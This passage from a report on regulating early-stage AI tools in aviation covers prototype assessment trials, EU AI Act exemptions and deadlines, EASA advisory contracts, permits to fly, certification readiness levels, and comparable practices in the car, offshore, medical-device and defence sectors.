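Developers and future users were more critical. They had difficulty applying the procedure, asked for operational guidelines, and wanted the toolbox to fit better with the way industry already validates its products. Their comments deserve more weight than the general praise because they would have to apply the procedure themselves. In the ISA trial, by contrast, Stroeve and colleagues found the methods practical and economical. Both findings can be true if the procedure works well for specialists who helped to develop it but is hard for a new team to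 follow.

HUCAN produced two validation reports, one on the procedure and one on the guidelines. According to CORDIS, both give results from the project's own case studies. Lanzi and colleagues' summary covers the experts' opinions but not how many experts held each one, and it gives no ratings or measurements from those cases. The ISA trial therefore remains the best public evidence of how the procedure works on a particular design.

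An earlier European project, ASCOS, also tried out its own certification approach on four cases: a system for managing failures on drones, an automatic system for recovering control of an aircraft, a surveillance system and a de-icing company. Each team attempted the first five stages, and the project revised the approach after receiving comments. HUCAN's developers have received similar comments but have not yet shown that a revised procedure is easier to use.

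### What the trials have in common

None of these trials followed a prototype to approval. They led to design changes, revealed missing evidence and raised questions for regulators, but no authority later accepted or rejected the early results. Most of the assessors belonged to the projects or had helped to develop the methods.

The prototypes had similar weaknesses despite their different purposes. Their developers had trained or tested them on narrow data, such as simulated flights at one airport, LEDs in a laboratory or traffic in one part of France. This is normal for research, but good results may not hold under the conditions an authority cares about.

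The protection against the AI's mistakes also tended to have less evidence behind it than the AI's normal behaviour. ISA depends on controllers to reject bad sequences, and nobody tested whether they would. SafeTeam's reviewers raised the same concern about controllers who rely too heavily on forecasts and drone operators who misread a map. A prototype team can start to address this with little extra work by including a few deliberate errors in the first user trial.

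## What can a regulator do before there is a product to certify?

The SafeTeam project concluded that it was too early for regulators to take a position on its three assistants. Before there is a product to judge, an authority can still tell a team what evidence it will want, supervise a trial, let an experimental aircraft fly, or start writing the rules the product will need. European law allows all of these, though one is not yet open to aviation.

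### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Few aviation prototypes qualify, because their developers hope to see them used in operations eventually. The others come under Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system is "placed on the market or put into service" (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so an air traffic organisation that builds a storm tool and gives it to its own controllers has put it into service without selling anything.

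Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulator. The simulator sessions with the runway assistant ISA were therefore exempt, but a trial in the Alicante tower would not be. Shadow operations are harder to classify because the system works on live data but influences nothing. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), consultations showed a need for guidance on both exemptions, and the Commission promised to work on it as a priority.

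Exempt research still has to comply with other EU law, including aviation and data protection law.

### How the Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act divides product laws into two groups. For products covered by the first group, such as medical devices, developers of high-risk AI must meet the Act's requirements directly. Aviation law is in the second group, where very little of the Act applies directly. The EU instead writes matching requirements into each sector's own rules.

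Article 108 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. These requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The duty binds the Commission rather than developers, and "take into account" leaves room to adapt the requirements to aviation. EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, are part of this work.

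*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, extended the duty to more parts of aviation law, including the rules on aircrew, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. It also clarified that a system that only improves efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. ISA would probably count as a safety component even if its developers called it an efficiency tool, because participants in its hazard study thought a false alarm could create a dangerous runway sequence.

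The same regulation postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed linking their start to the availability of technical standards, but the final text sets fixed dates:

| Provision | Date now in force |
|---|---|
| Changes to aviation law under Article 108 | 27 July 2026 |
| Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
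| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

An aviation team's compliance deadline depends on when EASA and the Commission finish the aviation rules, not on any of these dates. They could finish the rules before or after August 2028.

### Contracts with EASA

A team that wants EASA's opinion before it applies for certification can buy it. EASA charges by the hour under three kinds of contract, which EASA's *Innovation Services* describes:

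| Contract | Suitable for | What the team gets | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Partnership Contract (IPC) | A new concept that may not be feasible and that existing rules do not cover well | An assessment of feasibility, confirmation of the safety objectives where relevant, and a first plan for changing the rules | An airliner powered by liquid hydrogen |
| Pre-Application Contract (PAC) | A feasible, mature concept for which the rules are incomplete | Draft elements of the certification basis (the requirements against which EASA will judge the product) and of the means of compliance | A cockpit for single-pilot operation |
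| Technical Advice Contract (TAC) | A narrow technical question | A technical report | A new method for testing fire and smoke detection |

Under the contract, EASA must do the agreed work and the team must pay for it, but EASA does not have to approve the product. EASA requires the contracts to state that it cannot grant a certificate based on a PAC alone. It sets the formal certification basis only after the company applies for a certificate, so the draft basis could still change.

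The fictional drone adviser, at TRL 3, would be too immature for a PAC, which requires a preliminary design. An IPC would suit it better. The team could ask EASA what they would have to show if the adviser stopped drones by itself instead of waiting for the coordinator. The answer could influence the choice between level 2A and level 2B before the team had built either version.

Getting such a contract may be difficult for a small research team. EASA asks for the tasks, estimated hours, timeline and expected results in its request form, so the team must already know what to ask. EASA may also reject or delay a request if the idea is too immature or its staff are too busy. Teams with early prototypes could therefore wait longest for advice, even though they have the most freedom to act on it.

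The contracts are also less decisive for ground equipment. EASA's services cover ground operations, but a national authority would usually decide whether to approve a new control tower tool, and EASA's advice would not bind that authority.

Some early contact is less formal. EASA's *Research & Innovation* describes how the agency advises publicly funded research projects, either as an advisory board member or under a service contract. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA recommends that other authorities also hold early, non-binding technical exchanges. It suggests asking applicants to describe the system's purpose, limits, human role, data, test evidence and later monitoring before discussing the route to approval. Most prototype teams could give provisional answers by TRL 4.

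### Live tests and sandboxes

Article 60a of the AI Act, added by the 2026 regulation, lets EU countries allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products from the second group. A country must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The developer and the responsible authority then agree on a test plan. Several of the Act's general conditions for such tests also apply. For example, qualified people must oversee the test, and it may normally last no more than six months, with one possible six-month extension.

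The developer gets a legal way to collect evidence from real operations, but is still liable for any damage. Countries do not have to offer such tests, and a successful test does not replace certification. The article may also be of little use for control towers, because the Act's list of product laws covers aviation law only as far as it concerns the design, production and sale of aircraft, particularly drones and the equipment that controls them. The drone adviser might therefore qualify, but ISA probably would not.

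In a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, a team develops and tests its system for a limited time, following a plan agreed with the authority. The team receives guidance and a final report, which it can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. If it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act. The team must still compensate anyone its system harms, and the authority can stop the tests if they become too dangerous.

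Sandboxes are not yet an option for high-risk aviation products under the Act. Article 2(2) allows them for such products only to the extent that aviation law already contains the Act's high-risk requirements, and EASA has not yet adopted its specifications. Once it does, a sandbox could help a drone developer understand those requirements, but the developer would still need approval under aviation law.

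### Permits to fly

Aviation has long used permits to fly for testing unfinished aircraft. A permit allows flights by an aircraft that does not meet the normal airworthiness requirements, or whose developer has not yet shown that it does, provided that it can fly safely under defined conditions. *Disruptive Technologies Certification Standard Approach* (2023) describes flight clearance for a prototype as usually the first step in showing that a new design is airworthy.

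The developer proposes the conditions, such as where and in what weather the aircraft may fly and who may be on board. EASA approves the conditions if they concern the safety of the design, though some approved companies may do this themselves. The national authority then usually issues the permit, typically for up to a year. The conditions bind the operator and crew, and breaking them can invalidate the permit.

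Flights under a permit provide evidence only about the conditions in which they are flown. Suppose the DARWIN team wanted to test its assistants for single-pilot flying, and the permit required a second pilot who could take over at any time. The flights could show how well the assistants estimate workload, but not that one pilot and the assistants would be safe alone, because the second pilot might have prevented an accident.

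ISA could not use this route because it is not part of an aircraft. The air traffic organisation would have to manage a trial in the tower as a change to its functional system, even if the trial lasted only a few weeks.

### Three joint studies

Some of EASA's early work with companies has produced methods that other teams can use. Lanzi and colleagues refer readers to three studies from this work for learning assurance.

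The first began as an Innovation Partnership Contract between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Their 2020 report, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), used a network that finds the runway in camera images to help a pilot land. EASA and Daedalean asked which parts of conventional development assurance would fail for such a network and what could replace them. This work led to the W-shaped process that EASA later adopted in its guidance. They also examined generalisation bounds.

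A second report, about a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, followed in May 2021. It covered what happens when engineers install a trained model on aircraft hardware, and how explainability and the safety assessment fit into the process.

EASA and the aircraft equipment company Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of formal methods, in April 2023. A formal method uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a property for every input within a defined range, while an ordinary test checks one input at a time. The study used a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. Desirable properties included stability when the sensor readings change slightly and an estimate that does not rise as the signs of wear increase.

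ISA's developers could try something similar with their landing-time model by attempting to prove that a faster approach never produces a later predicted landing if everything else stays the same. If this were false, the analysis could produce an example where the model fails. Such a proof needs no long test record, which makes it attractive for a prototype. But the calculations become very demanding for large networks, and a proof cannot show that the developers chose the right property.

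The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project examined more varied applications: software that transcribes radio calls, a system that inspects aircraft for damage, and a collision avoidance system for drones. This variety matters because a method that works for a few numerical inputs may not work for images or speech.

None of the three studies led directly to the approval of a product. They focused on models that developers train and then freeze, and much less on the people who use those models. A team could apply all the studies' methods to ISA and still not know whether controllers would notice a false alarm.

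### Certification readiness levels

A team can use a certification readiness level (CRL), which the Clean Sky programme introduced, to track how close its technology is to approval. EASA is now developing the scale with Clean Sky's successor, Clean Aviation, and its CONCERTO project. CORDIS describes CONCERTO as part of the first European aviation research programme to address certification from the start of technology development.

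| CRL | What the level involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator becomes familiar with the technology and how people will use it |
| 2 | Everyone involved confirms the assumptions about its use and the safety objectives |
| 3 | A gap analysis shows which main regulations the technology affects and which need work first |
| 4 | There are main principles for technical standards, and a roadmap for new rules and industry standards |
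| 5 | An action plan covers the whole aviation framework, including air traffic management, operations, crew licences and maintenance |
| 6 | The regulator has the necessary technical knowledge and a first draft of the rules, through one of EASA's three contracts |
| 7 | Where needed, EASA has published mature drafts of general requirements or means of compliance |
| 8 | The product has its certificate, and the organisation that designed it has its approval |
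| 9 | The design, operation and maintenance of the system have proved themselves in service |

Levels 3 to 7 mostly describe the state of the rules, which a team can influence but not control. A prototype could reach TRL 6 while the rules for it remained at CRL 3, and better engineering would not change that. In that case, a funder's next sensible investment might be work on a standard rather than another simulator campaign.

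A single CRL can also be misleading because it combines the state of the general rules with the team's own contact with the regulator. If nobody at EASA has heard of the storm tool, the team's contact is below CRL 1. But EASA has already published draft specifications for level 2 AI, the kind of progress expected at CRL 6. The team would learn more by assessing the two separately.

The scale also cannot yet provide a common timetable for the objectives that HUCAN lets a team postpone, because it does not list the evidence a team should have at each level. For example, a team could reach CRL 5 without having set aside any independent test data. EASA says CONCERTO will add more detail, and EASN reports that the project has held workshops with interactive tools to teach people the stages and the expected deliverables for each. CONCERTO's grant ends on 31 December 2026, according to GSI's *CONCERTO*,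 so other organisations may have to maintain the scale.

### Listing the gaps in the rules

CRL 3 requires a gap analysis. *Disruptive Technologies Certification Standard Approach*, by researchers at the Italian aerospace research centre CIRA and the engine company GE Avio, proposes a way to do one for a technology that existing rules were not written to cover.

Regulatory analysts usually start with the existing requirements and check whether the new design meets them. The researchers argue that this can miss hazards that no requirement covers. They therefore start with the design and ask what could go wrong, how serious it would be and how rare it must be. They also compare the design with the existing requirements in the usual way, and combine the gaps from both analyses into one list.

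The example is a regional aircraft with hybrid-electric propulsion. On each wing, a gas turbine and an electric machine can drive the main propeller together, and an electric motor drives a smaller propeller at the wing tip. One battery pack and one power management unit serve both wings.

The researchers first listed the aircraft's functions and the ways each could fail. The worst failure they examined was a total loss of thrust on both sides, which they classed as catastrophic. Such a failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to the combinations of failed parts that could cause it.

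To calculate the probability, the researchers assumed that each part fails at a constant rate. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours, for example, has about a one in 50,000 chance of failing during a two-hour flight. They took most of the failure rates from a database of similar parts, but had to use engineering judgement for the battery.

The design did not fully meet the target. The battery's estimated failure rate was also several orders of magnitude higher than those of the other parts, so the researchers made it the priority for certification. That conclusion is reasonable even if the estimate is wrong, because either the design has to change or someone needs data to prove that the battery is more reliable than estimated.

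The comparison with existing rules showed that a hybrid system does not fit within any one of EASA's separate specifications for engines, propellers and aircraft. The engine specification has no category for catastrophic failures, on the assumption that the failure of one engine is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That assumption is weaker when both wings share a battery and a power unit.

The researchers sort the results into four classes. The last column of this table applies their classes to the fictional storm tool, with invented judgements:

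| Class | State of the rules | Possible example for the storm tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The requirement and the means of compliance both fit | Reliability of the data link |
| 2 | The requirement fits, but the means of compliance needs updating | Correct software, since reviewing code cannot verify a trained model |
| 3 | Both need changing | Controllers' training, which should now include practice without the tool |
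| 4 | Neither exists | Limits on how much the model's accuracy may decline in service |

To close the gaps, the team collects existing requirements, special conditions and industry standards, organised by technology and component. It then selects those that suit its design and proposes them to the authority in a certification plan. This "à la carte" approach comes from EASA. The team should discuss any class 4 gap with the authority first, because the two have to agree on a new way to validate the part.

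The researchers say their method still needs a trial in a real application. It would also need some adaptation for AI. The storm tool's developers could list its functions and failures in the same way, but no database contains a failure rate for a newly trained model. They could use the method to find missing rules long before they could show that the tool met a numerical target.

### Can an adviser still be a judge?

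An authority that has advised on a design may find it harder to reject that design later. Suppose EASA tells ISA's developers during an early contract that ten seconds of blinking seems long enough. If a later trial shows that controllers miss the signal, the same staff may be reluctant to admit that their advice was wrong. The developers may also feel entitled to approval because they paid for the advice and followed it.

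Early contracts could also favour companies that can afford them. Daedalean and Collins helped develop methods that their competitors may have to use. Their expertise was probably necessary, but a company prefers methods that suit its own products.

EASA's main safeguard is to keep advice and certification legally separate. The advisory services are voluntary, the contracts do not change either side's legal responsibilities, and the company still has to go through the full certification process. EASA can also publish special conditions for comment before it adopts them, so competitors and independent experts can object. The hourly fees are less of a concern because EASA also charges for certification work.

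These safeguards protect the formal decision better than they protect the judgement behind it. EASA's description of the services includes no rule requiring different staff to handle the later application. Separating the staff completely might be impractical anyway if only a few EASA specialists understand a new technology.

The risk depends on the kind of advice. If EASA tells the ISA team that it will have to prove that controllers notice a changed sequence, EASA commits itself only to a criterion it would have to set eventually. Saying that the display is good enough comes close to giving a verdict. A Pre-Application Contract mostly produces criteria. An Innovation Partnership Contract needs more care because it can include an assessment of the concept's feasibility.

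Refusing to advise would not guarantee independence either. If an authority first saw ISA at TRL 8, the developers would already have spent most of their money, so a rejection would do the most damage and the pressure to approve would be greatest. Early advice is therefore worth the risk if it concentrates on criteria and evidence, and if someone who took no part in it reviews the final application. EASA should also record which version of the design its staff saw and what they assumed about its use, so that if the developers later shortened the blinking to five seconds, they could not claim that EASA had already accepted the display.

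## How do other industries assess unfinished automation?

A permit to fly lets a developer test an aircraft that can't yet be certified. Makers of cars, offshore equipment and medical devices also need to test products before they are ready for certification, and each industry decides in its own way what a developer may do with them. Sometimes the developer decides alone, but in other cases an independent body or a regulator has to agree.

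### Questions for each phase of a car's development

More than 750 people tried out 70 automated vehicles in seven countries during the European project L3Pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2021. With support from EUCAR, the car makers' research association, the project also produced a guide for developers, *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021). The guide contains 155 main questions on 22 topics, mainly covering functions that drive a car on motorways or park it, with a driver who can take back control at any time.

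Each question belongs to one or more of five phases: definition, concept selection, design, validation, and the period after production starts. The questions on one topic therefore become more demanding as the design matures. This table shows the questions, in shortened form, about the manoeuvre that brings a car to a safe state when the automation can't continue and the driver doesn't respond:

| Phase | Question |
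|---|---|
| Definition | Is there a plan for a fallback? |
| Definition and concept selection | Does the concept cover different driving situations, and say when the manoeuvre starts and ends? |
| Definition to design | Can the sensors support the manoeuvre in all conditions, including after a fault? |
| Design and validation | Does the manoeuvre work as specified, and do the tests allow for other drivers' reactions? |
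| Validation and after production starts | Does the car reach a safe state whatever triggered the manoeuvre? |

HUCAN's list of postponed objectives has no such timetable. Here a team at the concept stage can see which questions are coming.

The code is a much weaker barrier. Cao and colleagues don't require a "yes" to every question, and they let each company decide how to use the questions. They strongly recommend recording the reason for leaving any question out. Nobody outside the company approves anything, so a company could answer "no" to the hardest questions and continue.

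Cao and colleagues allow the safety threshold for the driving function to differ between a closed track, the first road tests and the market launch. But they require the team to reduce the risk to everyone involved as far as is technically feasible at every stage. Before a test, the team should check that the function is mature enough for that environment, assess the danger to bystanders as well as participants, and decide what the test engineers will do if something fails.

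The code also describes a way to reduce road testing. Proving a highly automated car safe in real traffic would take well over 100 million test kilometres, and every change to the function would require new proof. The German project PEGASUS therefore built a database of driving scenarios from road tests, accident records and simulations, so that any manufacturer could test its function against them in a simulator. Cao and colleagues warn that such a database may miss rare events, so experts may have to add their own cases. A shared collection of difficult runway situations could help developers of tower tools in the same way.

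### The safety case for a road trial

A developer may also have to write a safety case before a trial on public roads. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The British government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials calls for one. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use.

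Suppose a company wants to test an automated motorway-driving function in five cars, each with a trained safety driver, on one 20-kilometre stretch, in daylight, for six weeks. Its safety case has to show that these drivers can take over in time, that the cars will stay on the chosen stretch, and that somebody will stop the trial if certain things go wrong. It doesn't have to show that the function copes with snow or that an ordinary customer would notice a request to take over.

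Approval for sale requires a much broader argument than approval for a trial. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the first international regulation for a system that takes over the driving task, an automated lane-keeping system must manage every situation it meets while active, including its own failures, without endangering anyone. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must be able to stop by itself. The original text allowed the system to operate only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Within those limits, the product has to be safe with any customer at the wheel, without the trained staff that the trial can rely on to catch mistakes.

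That reliance can fail, as it did in March 2018 when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. A trial's safety case therefore needs evidence about the people who are supposed to step in, just as ISA's developers need evidence that controllers notice a false alarm.

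### CERTAIN's repeated tests with drivers

The European project CERTAIN aims to collect evidence about drivers throughout development. According to CORDIS, the project will extend an existing safety assurance framework for automated vehicles and continue the assessment after the vehicles enter service.

*Human-Centered Design approach for Connected, Cooperative, and Automated Mobility* (Hentati, Jackson and Moldovan, 2026) describes a design cycle for the displays and signals through which a vehicle communicates with people. The team starts from published research and writes profiles of typical users, who differ in age, experience, culture and disability. It then tests designs through interviews, focus groups and simulation, revises them and tests again. The tests use pass/fail criteria for displays inside the vehicle and signals outside it.

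Setting those criteria is the hard part, because many existing guidelines are vague. One is that information should come "not too late, not too early". A novice or an elderly driver may need a warning well before an experienced driver does, so a threshold that suits the average driver may warn the people most at risk too late. Hentati and colleagues cite a better example: if a lane-keeping system can no longer detect the lane markings, it must tell the driver within half a second that it has gone on standby. EASA's objective to give "clear" explanations needs a similarly specific criterion before anyone can judge whether a system meets it.

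Hentati and colleagues also warn that very prescriptive criteria can push manufacturers towards generic designs. The alternative is to judge the development process, but that takes considerable expertise and money.

CERTAIN does not grant approvals or exempt anyone from existing rules. Its user interviews had not begun when the paper appeared, so there is no evidence yet that repeated cycles produce safer displays or easier approvals.

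### Technology qualification at sea

Offshore and maritime companies often buy equipment that no existing standard fully covers. DNV, a Norwegian company that classifies ships and certifies industrial equipment, publishes a method for such cases, called technology qualification, in RP-A203 (current edition DNV, 2019). The method is meant to provide evidence that a technology will work within specified limits with an acceptable level of confidence. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires companies to show by qualification or testing that new technology can meet the applicable requirements, and names RP-A203 in its guidance.

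DNV GL's *Additive manufacturing* (2017), published under the company's earlier name, explains the method and applies it to 3D-printed ship parts. The developer first describes the technology, its use, its operating conditions and its targets. The developer then splits the technology into elements and rates the novelty of each from 1 (proven) to 4 (demanding new challenges):

| Experience with this use | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
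|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The rating depends on both the technology and its use. ISA predicts landing times with gradient boosting, a method with a long record in other fields. But sequencing traffic in a control tower is a new use for it, so the model would rate at least 3. A team that considered only the algorithm's record might have rated it 1.

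The familiar elements, in category 1, go through ordinary engineering. For every other element, the developer lists possible failures and their causes, probabilities and consequences. For example, a 3D-printed pressure part might contain pores that weaken it, or its strength might vary between print runs. DNV GL recommends at least a simple check of the familiar elements too, because a new element may affect them in unexpected ways.

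The next step is a test plan, which links each piece of evidence to a claim about the technology and to the failure the evidence is meant to rule out. The plan also sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The developer then carries out the plan and compares the results with the original targets. The outcome may be approval, a redesign or cancellation.

A certifying body can issue a document at three points along the way:

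| Document | Earliest point | What the issuer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of feasibility | After the novelty ratings and the list of failures | Neither step has revealed an obstacle that rules the technology out |
| Endorsement of the plan | After the test plan | The plan is technically possible to carry out |
| Technology certificate | After the tests and the final assessment | The technology meets its functional requirements and reliability targets |

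The issuer may give a statement of feasibility before any of the planned tests have taken place, and the statement does not guarantee a certificate. Investors could easily read more into it, especially since developers use qualification to show investors and buyers how mature their technology is. The statement should therefore come with the list of failures that the developer still has to rule out.

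When no standard exists for a piece of equipment, qualification relies on evidence produced specifically for that equipment, without lowering the safety requirements. The equipment normally stays out of full service until that evidence is good enough.

Qualifying a technology can be demanding even when it is already in use elsewhere. For Norway's carbon capture project, Longship, the energy company Fortum Oslo Varme chose a capture process already used at a Canadian power station. But the exhaust there differed from that of Fortum's waste incinerator, and Norway's emission limits were stricter. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship* reports that Fortum therefore built and ran a pilot plant in Oslo before it judged the process qualified. At Heidelberg Materials' cement plant in Brevik, the qualification programme for another capture process included a test of about 7,400 operating hours.

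Neither company assumed that good results elsewhere would hold at its own site. ISA's team would need the same caution if it offered its Alicante model to another airport. The team would find the long test much harder to copy, because controllers working eight hours a day would need nearly four years to complete 7,400 hours in a simulator.

Fixed rules may follow once a technology becomes familiar. DNV introduced a special class for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2024, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). A separate DNV standard covers the competence of the people who monitor or control such ships from shore.

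### A few patients and an unfinished device

Developers of some medical devices reach a point where they can't learn what to improve from further laboratory tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then approve an early feasibility study, in which doctors use the device in a small number of patients before its design is final. The rules are in the FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs) for Early Feasibility Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2013). The approval covers only the study, so the developer normally still needs a larger "pivotal" study and permission to sell the device.

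Endovascular Today's *The FDA EFS Program*, a 2026 review by the regulatory consultants Dorothy Abel and Aditi Upadhye, explains the principle of "just-in-time testing". The developer may postpone a test if it would reveal nothing important about basic safety or function at this stage, or if a design change would soon make the result useless. Some bench tests may also need fewer samples than they would for a pivotal study. Basic requirements still apply, such as evidence that the materials won't harm the body, and the likely benefits must justify the risks.

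The developer justifies each postponement in a device evaluation strategy, which lists the properties the device needs, how each could fail, how that failure would affect the patient, what earlier evidence shows and how the study will limit the harm. The remaining gaps in the evidence determine which tests must be done before the study.

A graft that lines a weakened artery, for example, has to stay in place, because if it slipped, blood could press on the weak wall again. Tests of an earlier version might already show that the graft grips well, and a study could begin with patients whose arteries have a simple shape. A test that simulates years of heartbeats might come after the design is final.

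This resembles HUCAN's list of postponed objectives, except that a HUCAN team decides for itself what to postpone, while the FDA has to accept the testing plan before the first patient receives the device. An aviation authority could adopt the same check without changing any of its objectives.

During the study, experienced doctors monitor the patients closely and report to the FDA often and in detail. The developer may choose patients who face a lower risk or have few other treatments. Before they consent, patients must learn that the study carries more unforeseeable risk than a later one would.

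The FDA expects the device to change during the study. A developer can get a likely change approved in advance, provided the new version passes agreed tests. This could suit machine learning well. ISA's team already knows that it should retrain its model on real traffic, so it could agree now on the recorded traffic that a new version must handle and how accurate its predictions must be. The old version's record would still be little evidence of how the new one performs, but the team would not have to renegotiate the tests after every change.

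The FDA has approved about 60 studies a year through this route since 2017, with more than 4,000 participants in all. But Abel and Upadhye find no clear evidence that the route makes later approval more predictable, and they report that FDA reviewers can still demand as much testing as for a pivotal study. Their admission carries some weight because both are consultants who favour the programme.

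### Approving a limited activity

In road trials and early feasibility studies, an authority approves a limited activity and asks only for the evidence that activity needs, rather than judging the finished system. Aviation's permits to fly and the AI Act's sandboxes are similar. Technology qualification instead limits the claim, since a statement of feasibility covers only the concept.

| Practice | What somebody approves | What the developer may leave until later | What protects people meanwhile |
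|---|---|---|---|
| EUCAR code | Nothing; the company decides whether to go on | Questions that belong to later phases | A risk assessment before each test |
| Road trial | One trial | Evidence about other roads, weather and drivers | Safety drivers, and limits on place and time |
| CERTAIN | Nothing | Nothing | Existing rules; early tests use simulation |
| Technology qualification | A concept, then a test plan, then a technology | Proof of performance, until the tests are complete | The equipment stays out of full service |
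| Early feasibility study | One small study | Tests that would tell the developer little at this stage | Choice of patients, expert doctors and close monitoring |

These practices require less evidence because they limit what could go wrong, so those limits have to hold in practice. If a trial of five cars grows to 500 without a new safety case, the original one no longer supports the trial. Under all of these practices, developers still can't ignore a known danger.

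### Could a control tower run a limited trial?

The air traffic organisation could legally define the change to its functional system as six weeks of use under stated conditions, but this would be difficult in practice.

A doctor can try a new device on one patient without changing another's treatment, but a controller can't try ISA on one aircraft without affecting others. If ISA moves a British Airways flight ahead of a KLM departure, the KLM flight waits, and the delay may affect every aircraft behind it. The storm tool could send aircraft into airspace managed by a controller who doesn't know about the trial.

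The medical model of consent doesn't fit a tower trial either. A patient may accept extra risk in the hope of better treatment, but airline passengers would not know about the trial and would gain little from it. The road trial is a better model, because other road users also haven't agreed to take part. A tower trial would have to keep the risk to passengers about as low as it is now.

Shadow operation, with ISA's proposals hidden from the controller on duty, comes closest to full isolation. It could test ISA's predicted landing times against real ones, but it would be a poor test of whole sequences. If the controller chooses a different order from ISA's, the traffic develops from the controller's choice, and the team can't observe how ISA's order would have turned out. The team also couldn't learn whether a busy controller would catch a bad proposal.

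The organisation could instead let controllers use ISA only in quiet hours. Suppose one movement in 1,000 leads to a dangerous proposal, and the trial runs for two hours a day over 30 days. At 10 movements an hour, the trial would cover 600 movements, with a 55 per cent chance that no dangerous proposal appears. At 40 an hour, the rate in ISA's busiest simulator period, it would cover 2,400 movements, and that chance would fall to 9 per cent. Quiet hours are safer partly because the trial tests ISA on fewer movements. They would also leave out the heavy workload that makes a controller most likely to miss a mistake.

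Stopping a trial is also harder, because a safety driver can usually halt a car but airborne aircraft have to keep flying. This is manageable with ISA, since controllers give every clearance themselves and could go back to working without it. At level 2B or above, a controller might suddenly have to take over a sequence the machine had built, in traffic too dense to handle without the machine. Trials at those levels should therefore keep traffic low enough for controllers to manage alone.

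A tower can still run a trial in limited steps. After shadow operation, a second controller who is not directing aircraft could judge the proposals. The controller on duty could then use ISA in light traffic, with a colleague ready to help, and later at busier times. The organisation would write a new safety argument for each step and decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as the controller accepting a single unsafe proposal. Deliberate false alarms belong in the simulator, where missing one harms nobody.

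Other air traffic tools are easier to isolate. The team building the drone adviser could reserve a block of airspace over empty ground, fly its own drones there and simulate the medical helicopter. The coordinator would face real drones and real delays without putting any outsider at risk. So a limited trial can suit a fairly immature system if the team controls all the traffic, while a more mature tool for a busy runway may have to get most of its early evidence from simulation.

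## Does early assessment save time and money?

A team that assesses a prototype early spends money now in the hope of avoiding larger costs later. HUCAN's researchers expect this to pay off, but some are more confident than others. Stroeve and colleagues say only that neglecting certification objectives may lead to an expensive redesign. Lanzi and colleagues credit their approach with "significantly reducing the potential for costly, retroactive redesigns" and with bringing products into operation sooner.

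Neither paper measures whether early assessment saves time or money. The claim that it does rests on reasoning about how development works and on the favourable opinions of HUCAN's expert group. The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the savings exceed the cost of the assessments.

### When would it pay?

Suppose an assessment costs *A* person-days and has a probability *p* of finding a problem that would otherwise force a redesign at approval. Fixing the problem costs *E* now or *L* later, and the project has a probability *q* of ever reaching approval. On average, the assessment saves money if

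*A* + *pE* < *pqL*.

The six quickest methods in the ISA trial took about 75 person-days in total. As an invented example, suppose a problem takes 50 person-days to fix now or 1,000 later, and three projects in ten reach approval. The assessment then needs more than a 30 per cent chance of finding the problem to save time on average. If only one project in ten reaches approval, even an assessment certain to find the problem would save only 50 person-days on average, less than the 75 it takes. A safety scan, which took two person-days for ISA, would save time in that case if it had more than a 4 per cent chance of finding the problem.

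The formula leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost, and any accidents the assessment prevents, which could matter far more than the money.

### American weapons programmes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has compared the costs of many weapons programmes. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 handbook on assessing technology readiness, includes four cases from a 1999 study:

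| Product | TRL of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche military helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition, a guided weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car with adaptive cruise control and voice controls | 8 | None | None |

Both failures were military and both successes were commercial, so the difference in outcomes may have little to do with maturity. GAO notes that changes in scope and funding also added to the Comanche's costs. GAO's 1999 study, *Best Practices*, found that inflexible performance requirements sometimes forced managers to accept immature technology. Such requirements could also raise costs directly.

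Larger comparisons show the same pattern. In a 2006 review of 52 weapons programmes, GAO found that research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9 per cent in programmes that began with immature technology and 4.8 per cent in the others. A year later, GAO reported cost increases of 32.3 and 2.6 per cent for the same two categories.

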